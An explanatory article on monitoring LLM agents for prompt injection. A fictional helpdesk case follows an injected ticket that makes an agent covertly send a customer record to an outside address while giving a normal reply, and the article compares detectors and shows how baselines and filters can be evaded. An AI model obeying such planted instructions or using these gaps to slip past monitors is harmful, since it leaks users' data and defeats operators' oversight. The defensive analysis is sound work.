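# Monitoring deployed language models for prompt injection: comparing outputs with a baseline, or inspecting prompts, configurations and actions

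## What a deployed language model system contains and what a monitor can record

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that generates text by continuing the text it has received. The attacker writes text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the operator's or user's. The term dates from 2022, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Companies now connect models to mailboxes, customer databases and web browsers, where a model that follows the wrong instruction can leak or delete data.

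David C thinks there is a good chance that developers will never fix prompt injection the way they fixed older vulnerabilities. Operators therefore have to manage the remaining risk, partly by monitoring. They can check the system's answers, the text going into it, the configuration that shapes its behaviour across requests, and what it does while it runs. How much each of these can reveal depends on what it contains at each point in a request.

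### One request, step by step

Take a company whose helpdesk runs on an agent, meaning a language model that works in a loop and can call tools and read their results before it answers. This agent can read tickets, search customer records and send web requests. A support worker asks it to answer a ticket about a late refund. Below the complaint, the ticket's author has added an instruction to send a customer's record to an outside web address. The agent sends the record, and it also writes a polite, accurate reply about the refund. (The case is fictional, so it is no evidence of how often real agents do this.)

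The worker reaches the model through an application, ordinary software that the company controls, which assembles everything the model reads. The system prompt comes first and gives the company's standing instructions on matters such as tone and refund policy. The tool descriptions come next. In OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, each description has a name, an explanation of when and how to use the tool, and a schema for its arguments. OpenAI inserts these descriptions into the system message, so the model reads them as text like any other. The worker's message follows. Some applications then search a document store and add the passages that look relevant, which is called retrieval.

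The model returns either text for the user or one or more tool calls, which are structured requests to run a function. For tools like the helpdesk's, the model runs nothing itself: the application receives the call, executes the code and makes a second request that includes the result. The cycle repeats for as long as the task needs. For the refund ticket the model runs four times:

1. The application sends the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the worker's message. The model returns a call to read the ticket.
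2. The application fetches the ticket, adds its text to the history and sends the model everything so far. The model returns a search of the customer records.
3. The application adds the record it found. The model returns a web request, with the outside address and the record in its arguments.
4. The application executes the web request and adds the response. The model writes the reply about the refund.

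The attacker's text appears in all four runs except the first, so a filter that reads only what the worker typed would miss it. The theft first becomes a concrete web request at the end of step 3, when the application has the request but has not yet executed it.

### Why the model has no reliable marker for instructions

A language model receives a conversation as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes, even when a chat window shows separate messages from separate authors. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used model library, explains how software produces this sequence from a list of messages labelled system, user or assistant. Control tokens often mark where a message begins and whose it is. The model learns these markers in training, as a convention. Two models in the documentation, both fine-tuned from the same base model,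 use different markers, and either would perform far worse with the wrong ones. If the software leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, a model may continue writing the user's message.

A marker only influences what the model predicts next. Older technologies had a similar weakness, which engineers fixed by separating commands from data. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) gives the example of the telephone network, where commands to the switches once travelled on the same line as the voices, so whistling down the line could affect the switches. Signaling System 7, a standard from the 1980s, moved the commands to a separate channel. Databases were vulnerable to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the form's contents separately from the command, so the database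 never interprets them as one. David C argues that a language model cannot separate commands from data in this way, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far.

An application can partly protect the markers, for instance by stripping control tokens from a ticket before the model reads it. But according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026), attackers can also imitate a system prompt or search for phrasing that crosses whatever boundary the model has learned, and any learned boundary can be forged as long as the decision depends on token content and the model's own computation. The refund ticket required no forgery, since the model followed it even though it was correctly labeled as a tool result.

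Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn this into a theorem. A model first converts each token into a vector, its embedding, and the word "send" gets the same vector whether the company or the attacker wrote it. Suppose someone looks at one of the model's internal representations and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely beforehand. The best possible guesser errs with probability

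$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV}),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two distributions of representations lie: 0 if they are identical, 1 if they don't overlap. Any overlap means some error. Two further steps complete the argument. Untrusted text feeds into the same computation that produces refusals and tool calls, and finite training cannot certify that the model will behave identically under every possible re-encoding of the same content.

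The result has a limited scope. Single embeddings clearly overlap because operators and attackers use the same words. Pant and colleagues assume, but don't prove, that the deeper internal states, which also reflect position and surrounding text, overlap too. The theorem also rules out only a perfect detector. A distance of 0.98 between the distributions would mean a best-case error of 1%, so a detector could still be useful, although an attacker will choose text from the region where the distributions overlap. Finally, the theorem doesn't cover systems in which a mechanism outside the model decides whether a tool call may run. The helpdesk application could be such a mechanism, since it holds the web request before executing it and could refuse every address that isn't on a list.

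### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection, the attacker types the instruction into their own message to the system. In an indirect injection, the instruction arrives in material the system reads, such as a web page, an email or a tool result. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. The applicant needs no access to the recruiter's system.

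The refund ticket is an indirect injection, because the agent fetched it with a tool and the worker who asked for a reply did nothing wrong. If the company had set up the agent to receive each ticket as the user's message, the same words would count as a direct injection. The distinction depends on the route the text takes, so a monitor needs information about that route to check the right places. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a request into eight stages, from the user's prompt to the delivery of the answer. It marks injection as possible at every stage except those in which the model writes and the final delivery stage. The marked stages include the one in which the application requests a list of tools from a tool server, since the server's reply is also outside text.

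*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists tickets, web pages, PDFs, emails and code repositories among the content that an outsider may control. It also separates prompt injection from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to violate its safety policies. The two overlap, but a filter for dangerous subject matter may not flag the refund ticket, because sending a record to a web address is ordinary software behavior.

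### What each observation point records

Three parties may hold evidence of what happened. The model provider runs the model, the application operator (here the company) runs the software around it, and a tool supplier runs a service that the agent calls, such as a hosted customer database. One organisation can fill more than one of these roles.

| Observation point | What it records | When it is available | Who can see it | The refund ticket |
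|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming text | User message, retrieved passages, tool results | Before each run of the model | Operator and provider; a supplier has only what its own tool returned | The instruction, from step 2 onwards |
| Configuration | System prompt, tool descriptions, rules files, stored memory, permissions, model version | Before any request, and whenever someone changes it | Operator; provider has the parts that go to the model; supplier has its own tool descriptions | No change, but one agent holds both customer records and open web access |
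| Internal states | The numbers a model computes as it reads and writes | During each run of the model | Whoever runs the model: usually the provider, or an operator that hosts its own | Perhaps a detectable shift once the ticket enters |
| Tool calls | Tool name, arguments, result | Name and arguments once the model has written the call, before the application executes it; result only after execution | Operator and provider; supplier has the calls to its own tool | A customer record on its way to an unfamiliar address |
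| Network traffic | Destination, time and volume; the content only where someone can decrypt it | As the connection opens | Whoever runs the machine or network that the tool uses | A connection to an unfamiliar address |
| Final answer | The text that goes to the user | At the end, after the last tool call | Operator, provider and user | A normal reply about a refund |

No row of the table shows every party with full access. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) cites the same complaint about monitoring in general, that developers, hosts and providers each have only partial information. For example, the provider can read the web request in step 3 but may not know which addresses the company considers normal. The company knows its addresses but has no access to the model's internal states unless it hosts the model itself.

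By the time the final answer exists, the record has already left the system, so a check on that answer could at best discover the theft afterwards. In this example the check would miss it, because the execution was covert and left no visible sign in the reply. The configuration was available for inspection weeks earlier. It contains no trace of the attack, but it does show the combination of permissions that made the attack worth trying.

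A company's logs may not contain everything a monitor could record. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for how software reports its own operation. A trace is the ordered record of one run, made up of entries called spans, one for each step. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommend recording the number of tokens, the reason the model stopped and the name of each tool, and they require the name of the model wherever it is available. Recording the system instructions, the messages, the tool definitions, and the arguments and results of tool calls is opt-in, because this content is often large and sensitive. A company that wants the text can attach it to the trace or store it elsewhere under separate access controls, with a reference in the trace. The details may change, because the conventions are still in development and OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic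 conventions* have moved to their own repository.

With those defaults, the trace for the refund ticket contains four runs of the model and three tool executions, the last of them a web request. It doesn't contain the address or the record. If ordinary refund tickets need only two tool executions, someone might notice the third, but an investigator couldn't tell from the trace alone whether anything had been stolen. The defaults fall well short of David C's recommendation to log enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output as well as its tool use.

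### The measures of a detector

A detector sorts cases into flagged and unflagged. Suppose the helpdesk company runs one over 100,000 tickets, of which 100 carry an attack, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The true-positive rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. The base rate is the share of all traffic that is an attack, here 0.1%. It depends on the traffic, not the detector, and it strongly affects the share of alarms that are real. Of the 1,089 alarms in the table, 90 are real, about one in twelve. On a test set where half the cases are attacks, about 99% of the same detector's alarms would be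 real.

Most detectors produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless tickets. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds as the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless case. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

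Detectors with the same AUROC can differ greatly in how many attacks they find at a low false-positive rate. Suppose one detector scores 90% of attacks above every harmless ticket and the other 10% below every harmless ticket. A second detector scores every attack above exactly 90% of the harmless tickets. Both have an AUROC of 0.9. With the counts above, the first finds 90 attacks with no false alarms, while the second finds none unless it also flags 9,990 harmless tickets. A true-positive rate at a stated, low false-positive rate is therefore usually more useful to an operator than AUROC.

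Rates also depend on the unit, so a rate per run and a rate per ticket are not comparable. The refund ticket took four runs of the model. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs would flag about 3.9% of harmless tickets of that length if its errors were independent. Consecutive runs share most of their text, so the errors probably aren't independent and the true figure is likely to be lower.

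### Attempts, successes and harms

All of these measures require deciding what counts as an attack. An attempt occurs when the attacker's instruction reaches the system, a success when the model acts on it, and a harm when damage follows. With the refund ticket, the attempt enters the model's context at step 2, the success comes at step 3 when the model returns the web request, and the harm comes when the record arrives at the outside address. If the application had refused that address, the attack would have been a success without a harm, but the refusal would still be worth an alarm. David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may expose the early tries.

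Natanzi and Tang observe that the same string may be harmless in a sandboxed chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. A monitor on incoming text can detect attempted injections, but on its own it can't show whether the model obeyed them. If an agent does obey, the evidence appears in its tool calls, and network traffic is the record closest to the harm. If a ticket contains an injected instruction that the model ignores, a detector of attempts is correct to flag it, but an operator who only wants to hear about successes will count that flag as a false alarm.

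The choice between scoring against attempts and scoring against successes can change a detector's score a great deal. Suppose that 20 of the 100 attacks in the table succeeded, including all 10 that the detector missed. Its true-positive rate is then 90% against attempts but 50% against successes. This example is deliberately bad but plausible, because an attacker who rewrites a ticket until it reads like ordinary business may get it past both the detector and the model.

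## The case for comparing outputs with a baseline

An operator can monitor for prompt injection by checking whether the system still answers as it usually does, without looking for the attacker's text. This requires a statistical description of normal answers, called an output baseline, and a rule for how far a new answer may differ from it. If a planted instruction makes a helpdesk agent add a link to a fake refund page, the change in its replies can reveal the attack even if the planted text looked ordinary.

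The operator therefore needs no list of known attacks. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) evaluates prompt-shield, a filter that does need one because it matches incoming text against fixed patterns. The filter caught none of the attacks in one set from Garak, a tool that probes language models for weaknesses. The paper attributes the filter's poor results on subtle indirect injection to the nature of those attacks, not to a bug, and recommends adding output checks. However, the proposed check scans for toxic language rather than comparing answers with a baseline, and the paper leaves measuring the combined detection rate to future work.

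Comparing outputs with a baseline also doesn't require access to the model's internal states, so it suits a company that rents a model through a provider's API, the interface through which its software sends requests. It also exposes less private text to the monitor. For the refund ticket, the monitor would read the reply but not the ticket or the customer's record. Replies can still contain names and order numbers, so the monitor would still read some private text unless the operator monitors only the answers to test questions it wrote itself.

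The same comparison can reveal problems unrelated to attacks. Providers sometimes change a model without telling customers, and a prompt that a company tuned for the old version may stop working. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists other causes of changed outputs, including a different choice of graphics processor and routing errors that send requests to misconfigured servers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly queries to 189 live endpoints, serving models from 10 providers, over more than four months. The results suggest that undisclosed changes are pervasive, although the researchers had no record of the true changes to check against. If attacks are rare, a company may get more everyday value from catching these changes than from catching injections. But an alarm doesn't identify its cause, so someone has to work out whether the provider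 updated the model or an attacker got in.

### From normal answers to an alarm

The operator first collects answers from a period when the system was working properly. Software then converts each answer into numbers called features, the simplest of which is length. Character n-grams are counts of short runs of characters, which reflect spelling, formatting and web addresses. A sentence embedding is a list of numbers from a separate small model, trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings.

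*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) shows how to turn embeddings into a deviation score. Its targets are models that someone trained to misbehave on a hidden trigger, so its detection results don't carry over to prompt injection, but the calculation works for any text. The encoder gives each answer 384 numbers and takes about 8 milliseconds on a graphics processor. If $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the embedding of normal answer $i$, the average of all $N$ of them is the centroid $\mathbf{c}$. A new answer $r$ then gets a distance $d$ and a score $z$:

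$$\mathbf{c} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{e}_i, \qquad d(r) = 1 - \cos(\mathbf{e}_r, \mathbf{c}), \qquad z(r) = \frac{d(r) - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

The cosine is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so an answer close in meaning to the centroid has a distance near 0. $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances for normal answers, so $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which the new answer's distance exceeds the mean.

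Suppose the helpdesk company collects 2,000 normal replies to refund tickets, and their distances from the centroid average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.04. (All these numbers are invented.) It then scores another 1,000 normal replies that were not used to build the baseline. Ten of them score above 2.8, so the company sets the threshold at 2.8 and expects to flag about 1% of harmless replies. A reply that urges the customer to enter card details on a new website has a distance of 0.36. Its score is (0.36 − 0.20) / 0.04 = 4, so the monitor raises an alarm. The polite reply that accompanied the stolen record has a distance of 0.21 and a score of 0.25, so the monitor does not flag it.

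The company set that threshold using only normal replies. *Detecting Sleeper Agents* instead picks the threshold with the best F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. Calculating that score requires labelled examples of bad behaviour. An operator who uses only normal replies doesn't need examples of attacks, but also doesn't find out how many attacks the monitor will catch.

A centroid works poorly if normal answers fall into several groups, because an answer typical of one group can be far from the overall average. The nearest-neighbour method avoids this by measuring how far a new answer is from the most similar normal answers. It was one of the two strongest methods in *Text-ADBench* (2025), a general benchmark for spotting unusual texts. On most tasks, embedding-based methods also beat a language model that received normal examples in its prompt and rated how abnormal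 new texts were. The comparison somewhat favoured the embedding-based methods, because they learned from 1,000 texts per dataset while each prompt had room for only 100.

### Live answers and fixed test questions

If the operator scores live answers, the monitor checks every real reply and may detect an attack from the reply to the ticket that contains it. But a reply may be unusual just because the customer asked something unusual. Fixed test questions remove this source of variation. Software sends the same questions on a schedule and compares each answer with earlier answers to the same question.

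The hourly queries in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* worked this way. Each query requested a single token and the log probabilities, which some APIs return to show how likely the model was to produce various tokens. The researchers compared each endpoint's results from one 24-query window with those from the next. They reported a change only when the difference was above a fixed minimum and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's usual level, so that naturally erratic endpoints wouldn't cause constant alarms. One test used 28 input tokens and 20 output tokens, compared with at least 29,000 input tokens and 9,900 output tokens for the two other methods they tested.

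Fixed questions can detect changes only in the parts of the system they pass through. Questions sent straight to the provider's API, as in that study, test only the model and the provider's infrastructure. If the helpdesk company sends them through its own application, they also pass through the system prompt, the tool descriptions and any stored memory, so they might reveal an instruction that an attacker has planted there. Using both routes would help the company locate the source of a change, which is probably the provider if answers change on both routes, and something the company controls if only the application's answers change. Neither route would reveal the refund attack, because the attacker's instruction is in a single ticket that the test questions never cause the agent to read.

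### Yin's experiment on prompt injection

In *Grading the Graders*, Yin (2026) tested a baseline detector against prompt injection and needed five rounds of changes to reach settings Yin considered deployable. The evidence is thin. The paper is a single-author preprint about what different methods of checking a language model can guarantee, and the monitoring experiment is one of four case studies, all using one model family, deepseek-chat. Yin calls the empirical content "intentionally modest" and gives no sample sizes for the monitoring results.

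The first detector used one set of statistics for all answers. It had an AUROC of 0.82 on held-out data, but it flagged 92% of harmless answers when the inputs varied as much as they would in realistic use. Yin then compared each answer only with the baseline for the probe (test question) that produced it. The false-positive rate fell to 30%, and the detector still caught every attack in the paper's "strong" category.

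A separate baseline for each question can catch unusual answers that a pooled baseline would miss. Suppose answers to one question average 40 words with a standard deviation of 5, and answers to another average 200 words with a standard deviation of 20. With equal numbers of answers to each, the pooled average is 120 words and the pooled standard deviation is about 81. A 100-word answer to the first question is 12 standard deviations from that question's own average but only a quarter of a standard deviation from the pooled one, so a pooled detector would miss it. A harmless 400-word answer to some third question would be about 3.4 standard deviations from the pooled average and would probably cause an alarm. The first detector's high AUROC didn't rule out such false alarms, because a held-out set that resembles the baseline doesn't contain the third question.

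Weak attacks were harder to detect. Character n-grams helped Yin catch more of them but doubled the false-positive rate. Sentence embeddings raised the true-positive rate on weak attacks to 0.75 and left the false-positive rate unchanged. For attacks with covert execution, like the one in the refund ticket, the true-positive rate was 0.60 with every set of features, which Yin regards as a limit of monitoring outputs. That rate is less informative for n-grams. If their false-positive rate doubled from 30%, the detector also flagged roughly 60% of harmless answers, so it did no better on covert execution than random flagging would.

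It's hard to know how reliable these numbers are without the sample sizes. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.75 would be about 0.53 to 0.89 if it came from 15 of 20 attacks, and about 0.69 to 0.80 if it came from 150 of 200. Five rounds of adjustment could also have tuned the detector to its own test data. The large drop from 92% to 30% seems more trustworthy than the exact figures, because we would expect a large drop given the arithmetic of pooled baselines.

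A false-positive rate of 30% would be very high for live answers, but the operator can repeat test questions. If false alarms on repeated runs were independent, only 2.7% of harmless questions would trigger three in a row. A strong, lasting injection would presumably trigger all three, but requiring three alarms would catch only about 42% of weak attacks.

### A second test, with thousands of answers at a time

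Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) provide an independent test of output-based detection in *You've Changed*. They mainly wanted to detect when a provider had swapped one model for another, but they also considered injections that shift the overall character of a system's answers without making any single answer look wrong. For example, an attacker might want a system's product reviews to be slightly more negative on average.

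The researchers had Meta's Llama 3 70B write three sets of 3,000 fictional book reviews. One set used an ordinary system prompt. For the other two, they added a sentence that described the model as extremely sad in one set and extremely happy in the other, and told it to ignore that description. A dictionary-based program called VADER then scored the sentiment of each review from −1 to +1.

Dima and colleagues compared the sets with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For every possible score, this test looks at the share of reviews at or below that score in each set, and it takes the largest gap between the two shares. It then gives the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. The results for the two altered prompts were:

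| System prompt | Mean sentiment | Standard deviation | Probability, compared with the ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.584 | 0.532 | – |
| "Sad" sentence added | 0.420 | 0.614 | about 5 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| "Happy" sentence added | 0.480 | 0.560 | about 1 × 10⁻²⁵ |

The test clearly detected both additions, but the "happy" sentence made the reviews less positive. The operator would have learned that something had changed but could have misjudged what the attacker wanted. The method needed the large sample because the "sad" sentence moved the average by only about 0.3 standard deviations, far too little to identify any one review as suspicious.

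These results don't show that the method can distinguish an attack from ordinary maintenance. The researchers didn't test the effect of adding a harmless sentence to the system prompt, and many routine edits might change the sentiment about as much. The setup also favoured the detector, because the added sentence was present for all 3,000 reviews. An attacker might achieve that by altering a system prompt, but not by sending a single malicious ticket.

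Dima and colleagues also measured what happens when only some of the answers change, using mixtures of text from two OpenAI models. With 22,000 texts in each sample, the test detected a difference of three percentage points in the mixture every time from word counts alone. It detected a two-point difference in 84% of comparisons. It never detected a one-point difference, which amounts to 220 texts from another model, whichever feature they used.

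The failure at one percentage point is expected. If 1% of the texts change, the share at or below any given value can change by at most 0.01. With two samples of 22,000 texts, the test needs a gap of about 0.013 to reach the usual 5% significance level. Better features can't raise the 0.01 limit, so the test needs more data. If 1 text in 1,000 changed, each sample would need about 3.7 million texts for even the largest possible gap to be significant at that level.

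### Why an average hides rare attacks

A monitor that tracks the average score has a similar problem. Suppose an attack affects a fraction $p$ of answers and shifts each one by $k$ standard deviations. The average then moves by $pk$ standard deviations. With $N$ independent answers, random variation in the average has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{N}$ standard deviations. If the operator wants the shift to equal three standard errors before trusting it, then

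$$pk = \frac{3}{\sqrt{N}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N = \left(\frac{3}{pk}\right)^2.$$

If 1 answer in 1,000 shifts by two standard deviations, the average moves by 0.002 standard deviations, and the operator needs (3 / 0.002)² = 2.25 million answers to detect the shift. A helpdesk that writes 10,000 replies a day would take 225 days to collect that many, by which time the attack would have affected 2,250 replies. The calculation assumes that the operator knows the normal average exactly. If the operator had to estimate it from an equally large sample, each sample would need 4.5 million answers.

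The number of answers needed is inversely proportional to the square of the share affected. If 1 answer in 100 is affected, 22,500 answers are needed. If every answer shifted by 0.3 standard deviations, as with the "sad" book reviews, 100 would be enough. Comparing averages is therefore a good way to detect a changed model or system prompt, which affects every answer, but a poor way to detect an attack on a few customers.

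Scoring each answer separately avoids the dilution if the attack produces an unusual enough answer. An answer six standard deviations out moves the average of 1,000 answers by only 0.006 standard deviations, but it is obvious when scored on its own. An answer two standard deviations out is harder to detect by either method. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 23 in every 1,000 harmless answers are at least that far out in the same direction, so an alarm set at that level would flag about 23 harmless answers along with the one attack.

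### How a baseline absorbs an attack

The comparison assumes that the baseline describes normal behaviour. If an attack is already under way when the operator collects the answers, the baseline will include attacked answers. These move the average closer to their own values and increase the standard deviation, so later attacks look less unusual.

Suppose attacked answers score six standard deviations above the normal average. With a clean baseline, they would exceed a threshold of three. But suppose 10% of the baseline consists of attacked answers. The average rises by 0.6 times the original standard deviation, and the standard deviation grows to 2.06 times its original size. The same attack now scores (6 − 0.6) / 2.06, or about 2.6, so the monitor doesn't flag it. Held-out answers from the same period wouldn't reveal the mistake, since they would contain the attack too.

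Updating can also corrupt a clean baseline. Operators have good reasons to update, because products, customers and models change, and an old baseline produces more and more false alarms. Suppose the monitor replaces 10% of the baseline average with the latest day's average every night. If every answer shifts permanently by four standard deviations, the gap between the answers and the baseline shrinks to 3.6 after one update, 3.2 after two and 2.9 after three. With a threshold of three, the alarms largely stop after the third night, even though the system is still behaving as it did when they began.

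The comparison of neighbouring windows in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* also has this property. It suits a study that aims to date each change, but with hourly queries, it takes only about two days for both windows to contain nothing from before the change. An operator who used the method for security and missed the alarm would find no trace of the change in later comparisons.

The operator can keep a frozen copy of the original baseline and compare new answers with both the frozen copy and the updated version. A slow change then shows up as a growing distance from the frozen copy. The operator can also stop updating the baseline while an alarm is open, and replace the frozen copy only after finding an innocent explanation for the change, such as a model upgrade that the provider confirms.

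A clean baseline is easier to get with fixed test questions, because the operator can run them in an isolated copy of the system, with documents it wrote itself and an empty memory. With live traffic, anyone who can submit a ticket can contribute to the baseline. But a few controlled questions are a poor guide to what customers will ask, and a monitor that used the answers to judge live replies could have the same problem as Yin's first detector.

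## The case for inspecting prompts and retrieved text

An output baseline would have missed the refund attack, but a monitor on incoming text can check the ticket in step 2, before the model reads it. If the monitor raises an alarm, the company can withhold the ticket so that the agent never writes the web request.

Inspecting text also reveals attacks that fail. If the model ignores a planted instruction, its tool calls and reply look normal, so the incoming text is the only evidence of the attempt. If the attacker needs several tries, as David C expects, the company might learn of the campaign before any attempt succeeds.

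When a monitor flags a text, it also identifies the document that carried the instruction. If the text is a ticket, the company can trace the account that submitted it and search its other tickets for the same passage. If the monitor flags a strange reply or web request instead, an investigator has to work back through everything the agent read.

### What to log

Zhang and colleagues argue that companies should monitor the whole application in this way, and treat successful attacks as something to expect. Their model is endpoint detection and response, in which a security team continuously watches a company's computers and follows a set procedure when something goes wrong. For prompt injection, they would log different evidence for each route by which text enters:

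| Route | What to log | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | The raw text | Phrases that cancel earlier instructions; imitations of the markers that separate parts of a prompt |
| Retrieved documents | Identifier or URL, search rank, a hash of each passage, source, author, date of last update, and the text | Documents that often precede safety violations; unauthorised or sudden edits; commands in what should be reference material |
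| Tool results | Field names, data types, lengths, position in the prompt, and whether the text reads as data or as an instruction | Unexpected or oversized fields; commands where the tool should return facts |

A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if anyone edits the text. Comparing hashes would reveal a change to the helpdesk's refund policy or stored instructions, but a new ticket has no earlier version to compare. Position is also a weak signal here. Zhang and colleagues log it because models tend to follow text near the end of a prompt, but the helpdesk application puts every ticket at the end in step 2.

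They don't think testing can replace monitoring. Red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, happens at intervals and covers only the attacks the testers think of. They also think filters are insufficient on their own, because a filter checks one input, output or action in isolation. With their logs, an investigator could connect a mildly suspicious ticket in step 2 with an unfamiliar address in step 3. This is a position paper, though, with no experiment showing that the full set of logs catches more attacks than a filter alone.

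### Pattern rules and normalisation

The simplest filter searches incoming text for fixed patterns, such as a phrase telling the model to disregard its instructions. These rules run quickly, and an operator can see exactly why one matched. But Unicode, the standard for encoding text, includes lookalike and invisible characters, so a phrase can look the same to a reader and still fail to match. Software therefore first normalises the text, converting such variants to a standard form. Zhang and colleagues also propose logging how much normalisation changed the text, the number of invisible characters and the number of tokens per character. None of these measurements proves an attack. For example, some emoji and several writing systems use invisible joining characters.

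*Beyond Pattern Matching* reports how well the detection tool prompt-shield performed using only its rules. It caught about 92% of attacks that explicitly overrode earlier instructions and about 99% of attempts to extract data, but only 35% to 45% of subtle indirect injections, which lacked the usual override words. The test used 8,276 texts from three public benchmarks. All the texts were attacks, so the test couldn't measure false alarms, and the author was testing his own tool.

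A rule would probably catch text in the refund ticket that began by telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions, but it would probably miss a sentence saying that the refund process requires sending a copy of the account record to a certain address.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier can learn to detect attacks from labelled examples instead of following hand-written rules. It is usually a small language model that reads a text and scores how likely the text is to be an attack. (Activation probes are also classifiers, but they read a model's internal states.) *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes Prompt Guard 2, a classifier that Meta released in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters. If it flags a web page, the surrounding software drops the page before the agent can act on it.

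Meta tested the classifier on a private set of jailbreaks from sources it had not used for training. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the larger version caught 97.5% of the English attacks and the smaller one 88.7%. The first Prompt Guard caught only 21.2%, even though its AUROC of 0.987 was slightly higher than the larger new version's 0.98. The first version had also done poorly in an independent test in *PromptShield* (2025), catching 12.8% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1.03%.

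The helpdesk's classifier would mostly read tickets and database records, which look different from jailbreak prompts. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors on text of this kind. Two of the test sets came from simulated environments for agents. AgentDojo covers banking, travel, Slack and office work, and τ-bench covers customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu ran the correct tool calls in a clean environment to get harmless results, then planted attacks, repeated the calls and labelled any result that changed as injected. In τ-bench the attacks were in product names, which an outside seller might write. The third test set, BIPIA, inserts attacks into emails, tables and answers to coding questions.

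The table gives true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 1%. The running times are those Meta reports for 512 tokens on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

| Detector | Meta's private set | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 97.5% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 88.7% | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% | 19.3 ms |
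| PIGuard | – | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | – |
| Horizon-Labs | – | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | – |

PIGuard, the best detector on BIPIA, was nearly useless on AgentDojo. Liu attributes this to its training data, which included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. The BIPIA attacks behind the table's figures weren't among those inputs, but they came from the same source and sat in the same kinds of document. The training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the results containing those attacks and 55.8% of the results containing the other nine, so training on an attack's wording didn't help when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. Horizon-Labs was trained on structured tool results with planted instructions, and Liu found no copies of the test attacks in its training data. Liu's explanation is plausible, but only these two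 detectors' developers had published enough for Liu to check, and the check could find only exact copies.

Other comparisons also found no detector that was best in every test. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) found that larger language-model classifiers did best overall, but a simple word-based classifier remained competitive on an especially difficult test set. *WAInjectBench* (2025), which tests detectors for agents that browse the web, reports good detection of explicit instructions, but results that varied widely by detector and by attack.

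In Liu's tests, detectors ranked similarly by false-positive rate in the two agent environments, with a Kendall correlation of 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Their ranking by attacks caught was much less consistent, at 0.28. Before choosing a detector, the helpdesk could therefore estimate false alarms just by running each candidate over old tickets, but to estimate detection it would need to plant attacks in its own tickets.

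### A second language model as judge

A general-purpose language model can compare a ticket with the support worker's request and check whether the ticket contains instructions for the agent to do something the worker didn't request. A classifier that reads only the ticket can't make this comparison. For example, if the worker asked about a late refund, sending the customer's record to an outside address isn't part of answering that question, even if the instruction in the ticket is politely worded.

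Liu tried this with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using the probability of "yes" relative to "no" as the score. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the models caught between 54% and 78% of attacks in the two agent environments, fewer than the best classifiers did. Liu used only one wording of the question, and both models are small by current standards.

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models. Its benchmark has 38,675 pairs of web pages, identical except that one page in each pair contains an injection. Most of the injections come from real websites that a deployed browser agent had read. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score of the general-purpose models, but it flagged between 13.8% and 15.1% of harmless pages, depending on the page format. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 3.8% to 4.8%. If half the test pages carry an attack, the published accuracy figures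 imply that Astra caught about 97% of attacks on HTML pages and Opus 5.5 about 80%.

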